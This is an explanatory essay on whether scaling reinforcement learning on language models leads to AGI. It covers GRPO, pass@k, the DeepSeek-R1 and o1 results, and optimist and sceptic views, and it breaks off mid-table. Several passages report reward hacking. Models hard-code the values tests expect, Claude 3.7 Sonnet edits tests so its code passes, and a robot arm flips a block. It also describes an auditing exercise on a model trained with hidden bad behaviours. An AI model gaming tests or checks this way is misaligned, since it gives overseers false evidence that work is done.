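# Does scaling reinforcement learning on language models lead to AGI? The case for and against

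## How reasoning models are trained, and what is claimed about them

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, often at great length, before it gives an answer. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and the training procedure makes high-scoring attempts more likely. OpenAI released the first well-known reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek followed with R1 in January 2025 and, unlike OpenAI, published its method. Most of the industry has since adopted this kind of training. Some people expect that scaling it up will lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do the full range of human cognitive work. Others think it will stop producing gains well before that. Much of the disagreement is about what this training can change in a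 model.

### Pretraining and the base model

Every reasoning model starts out as a text predictor. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer feeds a neural network a very large body of text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each point in the text, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training then slightly adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it would give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The model at the end of this stage is called the base model. DeepSeek trained R1's base model on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

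For years, most of the progress came from pretraining. Toby Ord, in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), calls 2018 to 2023 the era of pretraining scaling. OpenAI increased the amount of pretraining about a millionfold between GPT-1 and GPT-4 while keeping the basic recipe much the same.

The score for this stage is the pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next in text it had never seen. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 (in natural logarithms). At one quarter the loss would be 1.39, and with perfect prediction it would be 0. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gives the company's own figures for loss on its internal code: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about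 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for the newest models. Nobody knows how low the loss can go, because real text is partly unpredictable. The loss also describes only the base model. Pachocki concedes that chain-of-thought reasoning drastically raises capability without changing the loss.

A base model contains a great deal of knowledge but is awkward to use. Nathan Lambert, who was leading work on further training such models at the Allen Institute for AI, told Timothy B. Lee in a December 2024 interview that they are mostly autocomplete. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), gives an example in which the prompt is an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B completes it with George W. Bush, then continues with governors, executive orders and unrelated calendar facts. Tülu 3 405B, the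 same base model after further training, answers in two sentences.

Post-training is everything a developer does to a model after pretraining. For the first ChatGPT, the developer began by training the model on questions paired with good answers. The next step was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the language model is trained to get higher scores from the reward model. This works, but the reward model only approximates what people want, so if training goes too far, the scores keep rising while the answers get worse.

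Reasoning models also draw on a finding that predates o1. In 2022 researchers found that language models solve more problems if the prompt tells them to think step by step. The text a model then writes before its final answer is called its chain of thought. Writing it helps because a network does a roughly fixed amount of computation per token, so a model that writes two thousand tokens of working does far more computation on the problem than one that answers at once. Later steps can also use the intermediate results it has written down. The computation a model uses while answering is called inference compute, as distinct from the computation used to train it.

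Prompting can improve a model's reasoning only so much, and worked examples by human experts are expensive. Guo, Yang and colleagues at DeepSeek (2025) also argue, in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, that a model trained to reason by copying people cannot reason better than they do.

### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Alternatively, a program can mark the model's answers. *Tulu 3* (2024), from the Allen Institute for AI, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for this method. RLVR keeps the setup of RLHF but replaces the reward model with a checker. In *Tulu 3*, an attempt earned 10 points if its answer was verifiably correct and nothing otherwise. The Tülu team used about 30,000 prompts, covering school maths, competition maths, and instructions with constraints that a program can test.

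The gains were small. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the score of the team's 8-billion-weight model rose from 84.3% to 87.6%, and that of its 70-billion-weight model stayed at 93.5%, which left little room for improvement. On this evidence alone, RLVR would have looked like a modest final step in training. Lambert traces the idea to work done in 2022 and 2023 on a smaller scale than later efforts.

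One round of the training goes like this:

1. The model writes several attempts at the same question. Each token involves a random draw from the model's probabilities, so the attempts differ.
2. The checker scores each attempt. For a maths problem it compares the final answer with the known one; for a programming problem it runs the code against test cases.
3. The procedure compares each attempt with the others at the same question and gives it an advantage, a number that is positive if the attempt did better than the group and negative if it did worse.
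4. The procedure changes the weights so that attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and attempts with a negative one less likely. The updated model then writes the next batch of attempts.

Methods differ a good deal in how they do the comparison. DeepSeek's is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), and its formula for the advantage of attempt *i* in a group of *G* attempts with rewards *r* is

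A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose the model makes 8 attempts and 2 are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right answer gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, about −0.58. Other outcomes work the same way:

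| Right answers out of 8 | Mean reward | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none to reward | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | none to punish |

Training pushes the model strongly toward a rare success and strongly away from a rare failure. If all 8 attempts at a question fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. The same happens if all 8 succeed. Many developers therefore filter their questions before training. According to Lambert, they keep those that the starting model solves 20 to 80% of the time.

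GRPO also limits changes to the model in two ways. It clips the effect of an update once the probability of an attempt has moved a certain distance, and it subtracts a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. The penalty was light in DeepSeek's main experiment, where the team gave it a weight of 0.001 and replaced the reference copy with the current model every 400 steps. An older method, proximal policy optimization, needs a second network of about the same size as the model to estimate how well an attempt is going. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves a lot of memory and computation.

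Two features of this procedure recur in the arguments about it. Every step in an attempt gets the same advantage, so training reinforces a detour on the way to a right answer as strongly as the step that solved the problem. The model also isn't shown correct solutions during this stage. Training strengthens only what the model itself wrote, so the model must have had some chance of writing it.

### Counting successes over many attempts

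That chance can be very small and still matter, and researchers have a standard way of measuring it. If a model solves a given problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the probability that it solves the problem at least once in *k* attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. If a model has a p = 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its pass@1 is 1%, which looks like failure on a normal test. Its pass@256 is 1 − 0.99^256, or about 92%. A benchmark's score is the average over its problems, which is the share that the model solves at least once in the allowed number of attempts.

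The same formula shows which problems GRPO can learn from. The chance that a group of 16 attempts contains at least one success is pass@16. When p = 1%, pass@16 is about 15%, so GRPO can learn from the problem in about one group in seven. When p = 0.01%, that falls to about one group in 600. When p = 0, no group contains a success unless training on other problems first raises p above zero.

Two hypothetical models, tested on 100 problems, show how pass@1 and pass@256 can differ. A steady model solves 60 of the problems every time and the other 40 never, so its pass@1 and pass@256 are both 60%. A scattershot model solves 90 of the problems 5% of the time each and the last 10 never, so its pass@1 is 4.5% but its pass@256 is almost 90%. The steady model is more useful in practice, but the scattershot model has wider coverage, meaning the range of problems it can solve within a large number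 of attempts. If RLVR only turns scattershot models into steady ones, it is sharpening, which means it raises the probability of answers the base model already gives without adding new ones.

Lucky guesses can inflate pass@k when k is large. This affects the maths test used most often in this field, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard competition for American high-school students. Its answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a blind guess has a 0.1% chance of being right, and 256 blind guesses have about a 23% chance of including the right answer. A correct final number is therefore weaker evidence of correct reasoning when a model gets more attempts.

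### What OpenAI and DeepSeek reported

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1 with two charts of its accuracy on AIME, one against the compute used for reinforcement learning and the other against the compute the model used while answering. Accuracy rose smoothly in both, but compute was on a logarithmic scale, so each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the compute. The result mattered because it gave developers a new quantity to scale besides pretraining, and OpenAI wrote that the constraints on scaling it differ substantially from those of pretraining.

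o1 also scored much higher on tests than GPT-4o, OpenAI's ordinary model at the time. On the 2024 AIME, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average (the appendix to the same announcement has 9%). o1 solved 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% when its most common answer out of 64 attempts was counted, and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 attempts. In competitive programming, GPT-4o placed in the 11th percentile of human contestants and o1 in the 89th. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, o1 beat the experts with PhDs whom OpenAI had recruited for the comparison. But on some natural language tasks, human judges did not prefer o1-preview, the early version, to GPT-4o. OpenAI didn't publish its training method, so outsiders couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning and how much from other changes.

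DeepSeek's account filled much of that gap. Guo and colleagues trained two models, and the first, R1-Zero, is the cleaner experiment. They trained DeepSeek-V3 Base directly with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, without first showing it human-written reasoning examples. A template told the model to write its reasoning and then its answer, and the model was rewarded for answering correctly and for keeping to this format. The team avoided neural reward models for the reasoning tasks because it had seen them lead to reward hacking, where a model finds ways to score well without doing the task.

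Each training step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, and the run lasted 10,400 steps, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. AIME accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% with a majority vote over 16 attempts. The responses also grew steadily longer, although the reward did not favor length. The model began to check its work, back up and try other approaches, and partway through the run it began using the word "wait" much more often in its reasoning. Not all of the gain was spontaneous, since accuracy jumped at step 8,200, when the team doubled the maximum length of an attempt from 32,768 tokens to 65,536.

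R1-Zero was hard to read. It mixed English and Chinese within a single chain of thought, and it was mediocre at anything other than reasoning. For R1 proper the team alternated between worked examples and reinforcement learning:

| Model | Training so far | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | Arena-Hard (general chat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 75.8 | 53.6 |
| R1 Dev1 | a few thousand readable reasoning examples | 59.0 | 66.1 | 77.0 |
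| R1 Dev2 | then reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 74.0 | 70.7 | 73.2 |
| R1 Dev3 | then examples picked from the model's own best answers, plus other text | 78.1 | 71.2 | 75.6 |
| R1 | then reinforcement learning on all kinds of tasks | 79.8 | 71.5 | 92.3 |

The third of these stages used about 800,000 examples, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). In the last stage the team brought reward models back for general requests, but only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training against them led to reward hacking. The added stages made the output more readable and greatly improved general chat, but they hardly improved reasoning. R1 scores two points above R1-Zero on AIME and four below it on GPQA Diamond, so most of the reasoning ability was already there after plain RLVR on the base model.

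It is harder to say what the model could already do before RLVR. The base model's training text contained a good deal of mathematics and code, and *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that this exposed it to a significant volume of reasoning. According to the team, the base model can therefore produce plausible candidate solutions, and reinforcement learning identifies the good ones and builds on them. So "without human reasoning examples" is true only of the reinforcement learning stage, not of the model as a whole.

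A revised version of the paper came out in Nature on 17 September 2025. R1 is thought to be the first major language model to go through peer review, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025). The referees pressed DeepSeek on whether it had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. The team denied copying reasoning examples from them, but acknowledged that the base model had learned from the open web, including any AI-written text there. Lewis Tunstall, one of the referees, couldn't be completely sure, but thought other groups' replications showed that the recipe works without OpenAI's outputs.

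The Nature version also gave the cost as $294,000, on top of roughly $6 million for the base model. In computing time, Lambert puts the reinforcement learning at 147,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip), about 5% of the 2.8 million used for pretraining. That ratio matters to both sides because a small amount of computing had produced a very large gain, and there was room to use more.

DeepSeek and other developers have since spent more on reinforcement learning, and the tasks have changed. R1 could not use a search engine or a calculator, and Guo and colleagues did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because each check took too long. Training has since moved towards tool use and software engineering. The model now runs inside what van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, call a harness, which is code that passes the model's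 commands to tools, returns the results and repeats until the task is finished. Lambert lists several open models from the second half of 2025, including Kimi K2 and MiMo-V2-Flash, whose developers ran reinforcement learning on such tasks.

An environment consists of a task, its tools, its simulated surroundings and its checker. In a typical environment, the model gets a code repository with a bug, reads and edits files, runs programs, and receives a reward if a hidden set of tests passes at the end. The basic logic is the same as before, but an attempt can now be hundreds of actions long and may still get only one overall score.

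### The claim, and what would count as AGI

The claim at issue is that repeated, larger rounds of such training will produce steadily more general reasoners and eventually AGI. This is much stronger than the claim that RLVR is useful, which hardly anyone disputes. It is also separate from the question of how soon AGI will come, since better pretraining or a new method could produce AGI even if RLVR stalled.

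The claim requires four things to be true. Performance must keep rising as developers spend more on training. Skill must spread from tasks that a program can check to tasks that it can't. Training must reach solutions that the base model would practically never have produced, because otherwise the base model limits what training can achieve. Finally, enough of this training must be able to produce every essential ability, including lasting learning from experience.

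Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek expect machines trained with reinforcement learning to surpass people at any task that a verifier can evaluate effectively, however complex the task is for humans. They also say that scaling up the method remains an open challenge for tasks without a reliable reward. Their position implies that scaling leads to AGI only if nearly all cognitive work is checkable, or if skill at checkable tasks carries over to other work.

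The answer also depends on the definition of AGI, and people use different ones. Some definitions are based on jobs. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, from the newsletter Second Thoughts, defines AGI as AI that could replace most workers, or at least most remote workers. OpenAI's 2018 charter similarly describes systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. These definitions mainly test whether ability spreads to hard-to-check tasks, because real jobs are full of them. But since they require only "most" work or workers, a system could conceivably meet them without being general in any deeper sense, if developers built an environment for each of a thousand occupations. That would leave the claim's "steadily more general reasoners" untested.

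The broader definition of AGI covers the full range of human cognitive work, so a single lasting gap is enough to fail it. The main question under this definition is whether the training leaves out something essential. In *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* (August 2025), Second Thoughts suggested that the missing pieces were memory, continuous learning and possibly judgement and insight, but acknowledged that every item was debatable and that it did not know the answer.

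François Chollet, the researcher who devised the ARC-AGI puzzles, takes a third approach, measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system picks up new skills. Under this definition, mastering a thousand environments counts for little unless the system also gets good quickly at the next one, for which nobody trained it. A model could therefore meet the jobs definition and fail this one. When o1, one of the first reasoning models, came out, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 results* reported a mismatch of this kind between its very strong exam scores and its only modest ones on ARC-AGI. Its score is no guide to what later models can do, but the gap between mastering tasks and learning new ones is still the right thing to look at under Chollet's definition.

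Opinion on the claim divides roughly into three views.

The first view is that it is true, or nearly true, that scaling reinforcement learning on language models leads to AGI. Its supporters argue that accuracy has risen with training compute, that developers can keep building new environments, and that better models help build them. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the index it tracks has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024, and supporters point out that this is roughly when reasoning models arrived.

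The second view is that reinforcement learning only draws out what pretraining put there. Pachocki describes AI development in roughly this way, saying that pretraining creates the capabilities and later techniques elicit them. Lambert long explained post-training similarly, but he now expects that explanation to hold only for lighter post-training than the leading developers use. AGI could still arrive soon if this view is right, but it would have to come from better base models.

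The third view is that general intelligence needs a different way of learning. A new employee improves from week to week by learning from a handful of experiences that no checker has scored. A language model's weights usually stay fixed after release, and on this view more rounds of RLVR before release won't make up for that.

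## The case that scaling reinforcement learning leads to AGI

A good short statement of the optimistic case comes from someone who doubts it. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, set out what he takes to be the leading developers' bet in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026). If they train models on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of varied environments, they will more or less have built AGI, because the models will have become general problem solvers along the way. Together with a starting point that Patel takes for granted, the argument has five premises:

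1. Given a checker and enough compute, RLVR produces expert skill.
2. Training in a great many varied environments produces general habits, such as planning, checking one's work and recovering from errors, and these carry over to new tasks.
3. Models learn slowly in training but quickly from whatever text is in front of them, so longer and better use of that text makes up for the slowness.
4. A developer pays for training once and millions of people use the result, so even very wasteful training is affordable.
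5. Earlier obstacles in language processing that looked fundamental gave way to scale, and the present ones will too.

Experiments could refute the premises about skill, habits and context. The premise about cost is mostly arithmetic, though applying it here depends on which skills people need. The last premise is an argument from history.

Some advocates of this case are very sure of it. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* (2026) that the debate over how far text models can go is over and that "it is going to go to AGI". Most advocates work for companies that sell models or training environments, so they have a financial interest in the answer, but they also see experiments that outsiders don't.

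### Expert skill from a checker

Sholto Douglas, who works on scaling reinforcement learning at Anthropic, defended the premise about skill in *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, a May 2025 conversation with Patel. He said the field finally had an algorithm that could deliver "expert human reliability and performance, given the right feedback loop", though he thought developers had so far shown this conclusively only in competitive programming and mathematics. He added that models had handled tasks of the highest intellectual difficulty in several fields but were only beginning to manage long ones.

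Douglas used "feedback loop" to mean a signal of whether the answer was really right. People are poor judges of that, partly because they tend to prefer longer answers, so reinforcement learning from human feedback made models more agreeable without necessarily making them better at hard problems. Unit tests and known answers are much harder to game, though Douglas described models that worked out the values a test expected and wrote them in directly. His view implies that AI will probably help to win a Nobel Prize before it writes a novel that deserves a Pulitzer, because scientific work has built-in layers of checks that a novel lacks.

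The language model matters as much as the checker. Douglas recalled that in reinforcement learning papers from around 2017, the learning curves stay flat for a long time while the agent figures out the basic mechanics of its world, then rise sharply. An agent without pretraining would almost never fix a bug in a large program by luck, so it would almost never get a first reward to learn from. A pretrained model solves some of the basic tasks from the start, so it skips the flat stretch.

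Sceptics object that reinforcement learning on language models only brings out what the model already knew. Douglas replied that the best-known experiment behind this objection used Llama and Qwen models and, he believed, far less compute for reinforcement learning than their developers had used for pretraining. He treats compute as a rough measure of how much new knowledge a stage of training can add. If he is right, models should start to solve problems that the base model could not as compute for reinforcement learning approaches compute for pretraining. He was speaking from memory and gave no data of his own, so his reply is only a hypothesis.

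If models stalled well below experts on a task with a reliable checker and plenty of compute behind it, that would refute the premise. Douglas named computer use, meaning the operation of ordinary software through the screen, as a candidate. He said he would be extremely surprised if reasonably robust computer-use agents didn't exist within a year. If they didn't, he would expect progress to take longer, though he allowed that developers might have put all their effort into software engineering instead. He forecast that by about the same date, coding agents could do close to a junior engineer's day of work.

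The forecast came true for coding but held up less well for computer use. In June 2026 Patel was still asking why computer use had progressed so slowly, given that a program can easily confirm whether an order went through. His main explanation was that a thousand copies of an agent can practise on identical copies of a code repository, whereas Amazon will block a thousand bots trying the same checkout. If he is right, the premise still holds in a narrower form, where expert skill requires a checker, compute and an environment that a developer can copy and reset.

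### The comparison with AlphaZero

Douglas answers the sceptics by pointing to Google DeepMind's game-playing programs. AlphaGo beat the world's best Go players in 2016 and 2017. Its successor, AlphaZero, reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself, without learning from human games. People had given it almost nothing beyond the rules, so reinforcement learning can't be limited to drawing out what people put in. Douglas concludes that nothing in the method's structure stops it from giving a network new knowledge, as long as the reward is clean and the developer spends enough.

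That much seems right. But games suit this kind of training far better than most work does, and the differences are large.

A game can be simulated perfectly. The rules of Go define it completely, so a program can easily play millions of games, return to any position and try another move. Nobody can replay a lawsuit or a product launch that way. A game's score is also a complete measure of success because winning is the only goal, whereas software tests capture only part of what people want from software. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Dylan Patel and AJ, 2025), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, gives examples of systems that met the measure without doing what people wanted. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes edited the tests so that its code would pass. In an older experiment, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one. They rewarded it for the height of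 the red block's bottom face, and it learned to flip the red block upside down.

Games also give much more feedback than language model tasks. When a program plays itself, one side normally wins, so there is nearly always something to learn, whereas a language model that fails every attempt at a task learns nothing from it. AlphaGo also gets feedback on individual moves. Before each move, it searches through possible continuations and finds a better move than its network would have picked on its own. Training then teaches the network to pick that move, so a 200-move game provides about 200 corrected moves. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Eric Jang*, the robotics researcher Eric Jang explains how to build AlphaGo and contrasts this feedback with language model training, where one score at the end covers an attempt of more than 100,000 tokens.

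Others take AlphaZero as evidence that AGI is far off. It could explore and reach a very high level of skill, yet it wasn't an early form of AGI that needed only a few additions. Patel recalled hearing this argument from Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who have since argued for a large expansion of reinforcement learning. Douglas answered that AlphaZero lacked the broad conceptual understanding of language and the world that a general system needs before it can earn rewards on real tasks, and that pretraining now provides this understanding.

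This is a fair explanation of why language models might succeed where AlphaZero didn't, but it also means that AlphaZero's results can't establish that they will. The programs are evidence of how high skill can go within one fully specified domain. The optimists' argument next requires skill to spread from one domain to others, and the programs provide no evidence about that.

### General habits from many environments

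Douglas expects reinforcement learning to produce models that are good at many tasks, as pretraining did. When models were the size of GPT-2 (2019), developers got the best results by training a model further on each task. By GPT-4, the variety of the training text and the total compute had grown so much that one general model did better than the smaller specialised ones. He thinks reinforcement learning is going through the same stages. Models are, in his view, very good at whatever developers train them on and uneven elsewhere, but more compute will even out their performance.

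Douglas had one good example of transfer. A team at Anthropic had secretly trained a model to believe that AI models have 52 bad behaviours, such as recommending chocolate in recipes, and to act accordingly. Other teams then had three days to find out what was wrong with it. A version of Claude, given the tools that the company's researchers use to look inside networks, solved the same puzzle. It noticed the odd preference for chocolate and made up a request for advice on tomato soup to test it. Douglas said Anthropic had never used reinforcement learning to train Claude for this job. But the job draws on programming and reasoning, which developers train heavily, so the example shows transfer to a neighbouring task. Trenton Bricken, the colleague who described the agent, said in the same conversation that the habit of backing up and trying another approach wasn't yet generalising very well.

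Mathematics is the other main source of hope. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI* (2026) reports a discussion with two OpenAI researchers, Sébastien Bubeck and Ernest Ryu. Bubeck argues that a proof can take days or years of consistent reasoning, and a single mistake invalidates it. A system that can produce long proofs must therefore be able to notice and repair its own errors, and that ability is useful everywhere. He says students learn mathematics for much the same reason, since few will ever write proofs. He adds that OpenAI's training methods aren't specific to mathematics. He measures progress in what he calls AGI time, the length of human thinking that a model can reproduce. Models went from minutes to days or even a week in two years, and the next target is weeks and months.

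Ryu's experience supports only part of this. With ChatGPT's help, he solved a 42-year-old problem about Nesterov's method, a standard technique in optimisation, in twelve hours over three evenings. He had previously spent more than forty hours on it without AI and made no progress. But Ryu caught the errors and chose the promising directions himself, so at that stage the human supplied the habit that Bubeck expects to transfer. Models have since proved much harder results, and their ability to reason at length in mathematics is no longer in serious doubt. It is still unclear whether the habit carries over to fields where errors are harder to spot. A model that proved deep theorems but kept making elementary, uncorrected mistakes in, say, planning a project would count heavily against Bubeck's argument.

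The founders of poolside, a company that trains coding models, make a similar case for software. In Wang, Zinov and colleagues' *poolside's journey to AGI*, an undated company statement, they call software engineering a proxy for general intelligence because it takes broad knowledge, deep planning and intricate reasoning, and because every experiment runs on a computer. They report running millions of coding environments built from open-source projects, in which compilers and tests give the model immediate feedback. They also argue that the web contains a limited amount of hard, high-quality text, most of which records finished products without the thinking that led to them, while practice in environments generates new data for as long as a developer pays for it. They want to use reinforcement learning on the existing text too, having a model try different lines of thought that might explain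 a given text, to recover some of the missing reasoning.

Developers can also get breadth by making more kinds of work checkable. Dylan Patel and AJ, who wrote that reinforcement learning could be the last paradigm needed before AGI, rely heavily on this idea. A developer can have experts write a rubric, a list of what a good answer should contain, and have a second model grade attempts against it. More than 260 physicians wrote such rubrics for OpenAI's HealthBench, a test of medical answers. Patel and AJ argue that developers can train a model to improve at anything they can measure this way, and they expect the labs to end up training across hundreds of specialised domains. This would help a great deal if AGI means doing most jobs. It gives less support to the claim that models acquire general habits, since developers would be training each skill separately.

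Patel put a similar objection to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in February 2026. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on the interview, reports that Amodei gave 90% odds of what he calls a country of geniuses in a data center within ten years, and named the need for verification as one of his concerns. When Patel suggested that this need means the models aren't general, Amodei answered that there is already plenty of generalisation.

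A developer could test this premise by training models on, say, ten, a hundred and a thousand kinds of environment and measuring each model on kinds it wasn't trained on. If scores on the unfamiliar kinds keep rising with the number of training kinds, that supports the premise. If they level off while scores on the training kinds keep rising, each new skill needs its own environment, and scaling produces a longer list of specialities.

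### Mechanize's proposal

One group of optimists thinks that current training generalises badly and that much more of it would fix the problem. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make this argument in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, written on behalf of Mechanize, a company that builds and sells reinforcement learning environments. Mechanize has a commercial interest in the conclusion that developers need many more environments, and the essay ends by inviting engineers to come and build them.

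Barnett and colleagues base their argument on GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Before GPT-3, developers pretrained a model and then trained it further for each task. GPT-3 could often do a new task after seeing a few examples in its prompt, and it frequently beat the specialised models. Barnett and colleagues think reinforcement learning is still at the stage before GPT-3. Developers train on a small number of narrow environments, and the resulting abilities break down outside them. They predict that models trained on thousands of varied environments will adapt quickly to entirely new tasks.

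They estimate the amount of training by counting how long people would take to do the same tasks. They assume that DeepSeek trained R1 on about 600,000 mathematics problems. At five minutes each, that is 3 million minutes, or about six years of continuous work. They put the compute for R1's reinforcement learning at about 6 × 10²³ operations, and a budget comparable to the pretraining of a leading model at about 6 × 10²⁶, a thousand times as much. If a developer reuses each task as often as DeepSeek did, the material has to grow in proportion:

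6 years × (6 × 10²⁶ / 6 × 10²³) = 6,000 years

They put the likely order of magnitude at 10,000 years, which they say is about the human effort that went into Windows Server 2008 or the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. That is roughly a billion five-minute problems, or 120,000 tasks that would each take a month of continuous work.

The inputs are shaky, as the authors partly admit. Doubling the number of attempts a model makes at each task halves the number of tasks needed to use the same compute. The figure for R1 may also be too high. R1-Zero's whole run covered at most 333,000 different questions, and starting from that number would give about 3,000 years. A bigger problem is that the calculation only estimates how much material would use up a pretraining-sized budget. It doesn't imply that generality appears at that point. The authors note that people would have needed tens of thousands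 of years to write GPT-3's training text, which makes the two quantities look similar, but a year of solving problems needn't teach a model the same amount as a year of writing.

Designing that many tasks by hand would be impractical, so Barnett and colleagues propose to take them from existing software, which, like text, is abundant online. In replication training, the model gets a detailed specification of a program and has to write one that behaves identically. A checker then compares the two programs' behaviour. Simple command-line tools for encryption would come first, followed by websites, professional software and games. To reproduce a tool of 10,000 lines, a model has to read instructions closely, notice its earlier mistakes, and keep working carefully even when a half-right version would look good enough. The optimistic case depends on these general habits.

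Replication training resembles GPT-3's training least in variety. People wrote GPT-3's training text for all kinds of purposes, from recipes to legal arguments. Replication tasks all have a complete specification and a known right answer, so they leave out the work of finding out what the customer wants, which is a large part of many jobs. Barnett and colleagues concede that exact replication is unusual in everyday engineering and that good tests take a lot of work to write. They also doubt that replication training will be enough to automate all labour. They say models trained this way could be excellent programmers but still be poor at management and at planning outside software. They describe replication training as a bridge to some further paradigm, which is a weaker claim than that scaling it leads to AGI.

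If a model trained on replication at roughly the proposed scale still needed special training for each unfamiliar environment, their prediction would be wrong and the analogy to GPT-3 would not hold.

### Slow to train, quick to use

Models need far more practice than people do. Patel puts the ratio at around a million to one. In his account, optimists accept this but think it matters less than it seems, because training happens once and its cost is spread over billions of sessions with users.

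Suppose a person needs 100 hours to learn a skill, and a model needs a million times that, or 100 million hours of simulated practice. If the skill comes up in a billion sessions, that is six minutes of practice per session, which is a small amount. If it comes up in only 10,000 sessions, because it concerns the habits of one firm or one client, that is 10,000 hours per session. The argument therefore works only for skills that very many people share. It would be undermined if much of what makes people good at their jobs turned out to be specific to one firm or client and to go out of date.

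The premise about context is supposed to cover the local part. A model's context window is the text it can take into account at one time, including instructions, documents and its own earlier work. Within a session, a model can learn from a handful of examples or corrections without changing its weights. People often say that a new employee isn't worth the salary for the first six months, and optimists, as Patel tells it, would fit those six months into the context window. Researchers keep finding ways to lengthen the window, and models have handled longer and more ambitious tasks as reinforcement learning has grown. If these trends continue, models may not need continual learning in the sense of updating their weights after release.

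Douglas was less committed on this point. He called it an interesting open question whether raw intelligence and written notes are enough, or whether a model has to change its weights for each user, and he said developers had so far explored only the notes. He suspected that models would become incredibly good at working for Patel's podcast if it could supply its own training loop, but customers had no way to do that.

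To test the premise, one could give a model the complete record of someone's first six months in a job and see whether it performs like a person with that experience. The premise would fail if performance stopped improving, or got worse, as the record grew longer. Amodei told Patel that a model trained on short contexts may degrade when it has to handle long ones. Patel sees this as a warning, though he admits he may be reading too much into it. The degradation could also go away once developers train on longer tasks.

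### The record of obstacles giving way

*AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) is a September 2026 conversation with three people who train models for a living: John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines; Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the model developer Zyphra; and Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at Baseten. Much of their discussion bears on the argument from history. A Chinese report, 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from recursive self-improvement?"), covers the conversation in detail.

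Schulman remembered an intuition from OpenAI's early days that predicting the next token would never lead to intelligence, because the interesting parts of a text make up a tiny share of the loss and noise would drown them out. The argument was reasonable but turned out to be wrong. He added that the most important advances have tended to come from kinds of generalisation that nobody had good reason to expect, including generalisation from checkable tasks to less checkable ones. This helps the optimists because it means a persuasive argument for a barrier is weak evidence that the barrier exists, though it doesn't help anyone predict which unexpected generalisation will come next.

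Reinforcement learning had done better than many people expected a year earlier, and Millidge offered two reasons. First, a model that learns from worked examples has to imitate every token in them, including incidental ones, whereas in reinforcement learning it learns only from whether its attempt succeeded, so the signal that matters stands out. Second, developers now train models on large amounts of synthetic reasoning text in an intermediate stage before reinforcement learning. He estimated that this stage brings a model about 80% of the way to its final performance. If so, some of the progress that people credit to reinforcement learning comes from that earlier stage.

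O'Neill instead compared this history to Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, which looks smooth on a graph but depended on a series of separate inventions. Pretraining ran into diminishing returns, and then reinforcement learning on language models brought a new round of progress. Another invention of that size may be necessary, and he isn't sure that models trained in today's environments could come up with it. His account fits the record better than the claim that scale alone removed every obstacle. It leaves room for optimism about AI in general but weakens the case that scaling reinforcement learning will lead to AGI.

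The three also gave forecasts, counted from September 2026:

| | AI that can do a remote office worker's job | AI that beats top human experts at all cognitive work on a computer |
|---|---|---|
| Schulman | about 1 year, with uneven abilities | 3 to 4 years |
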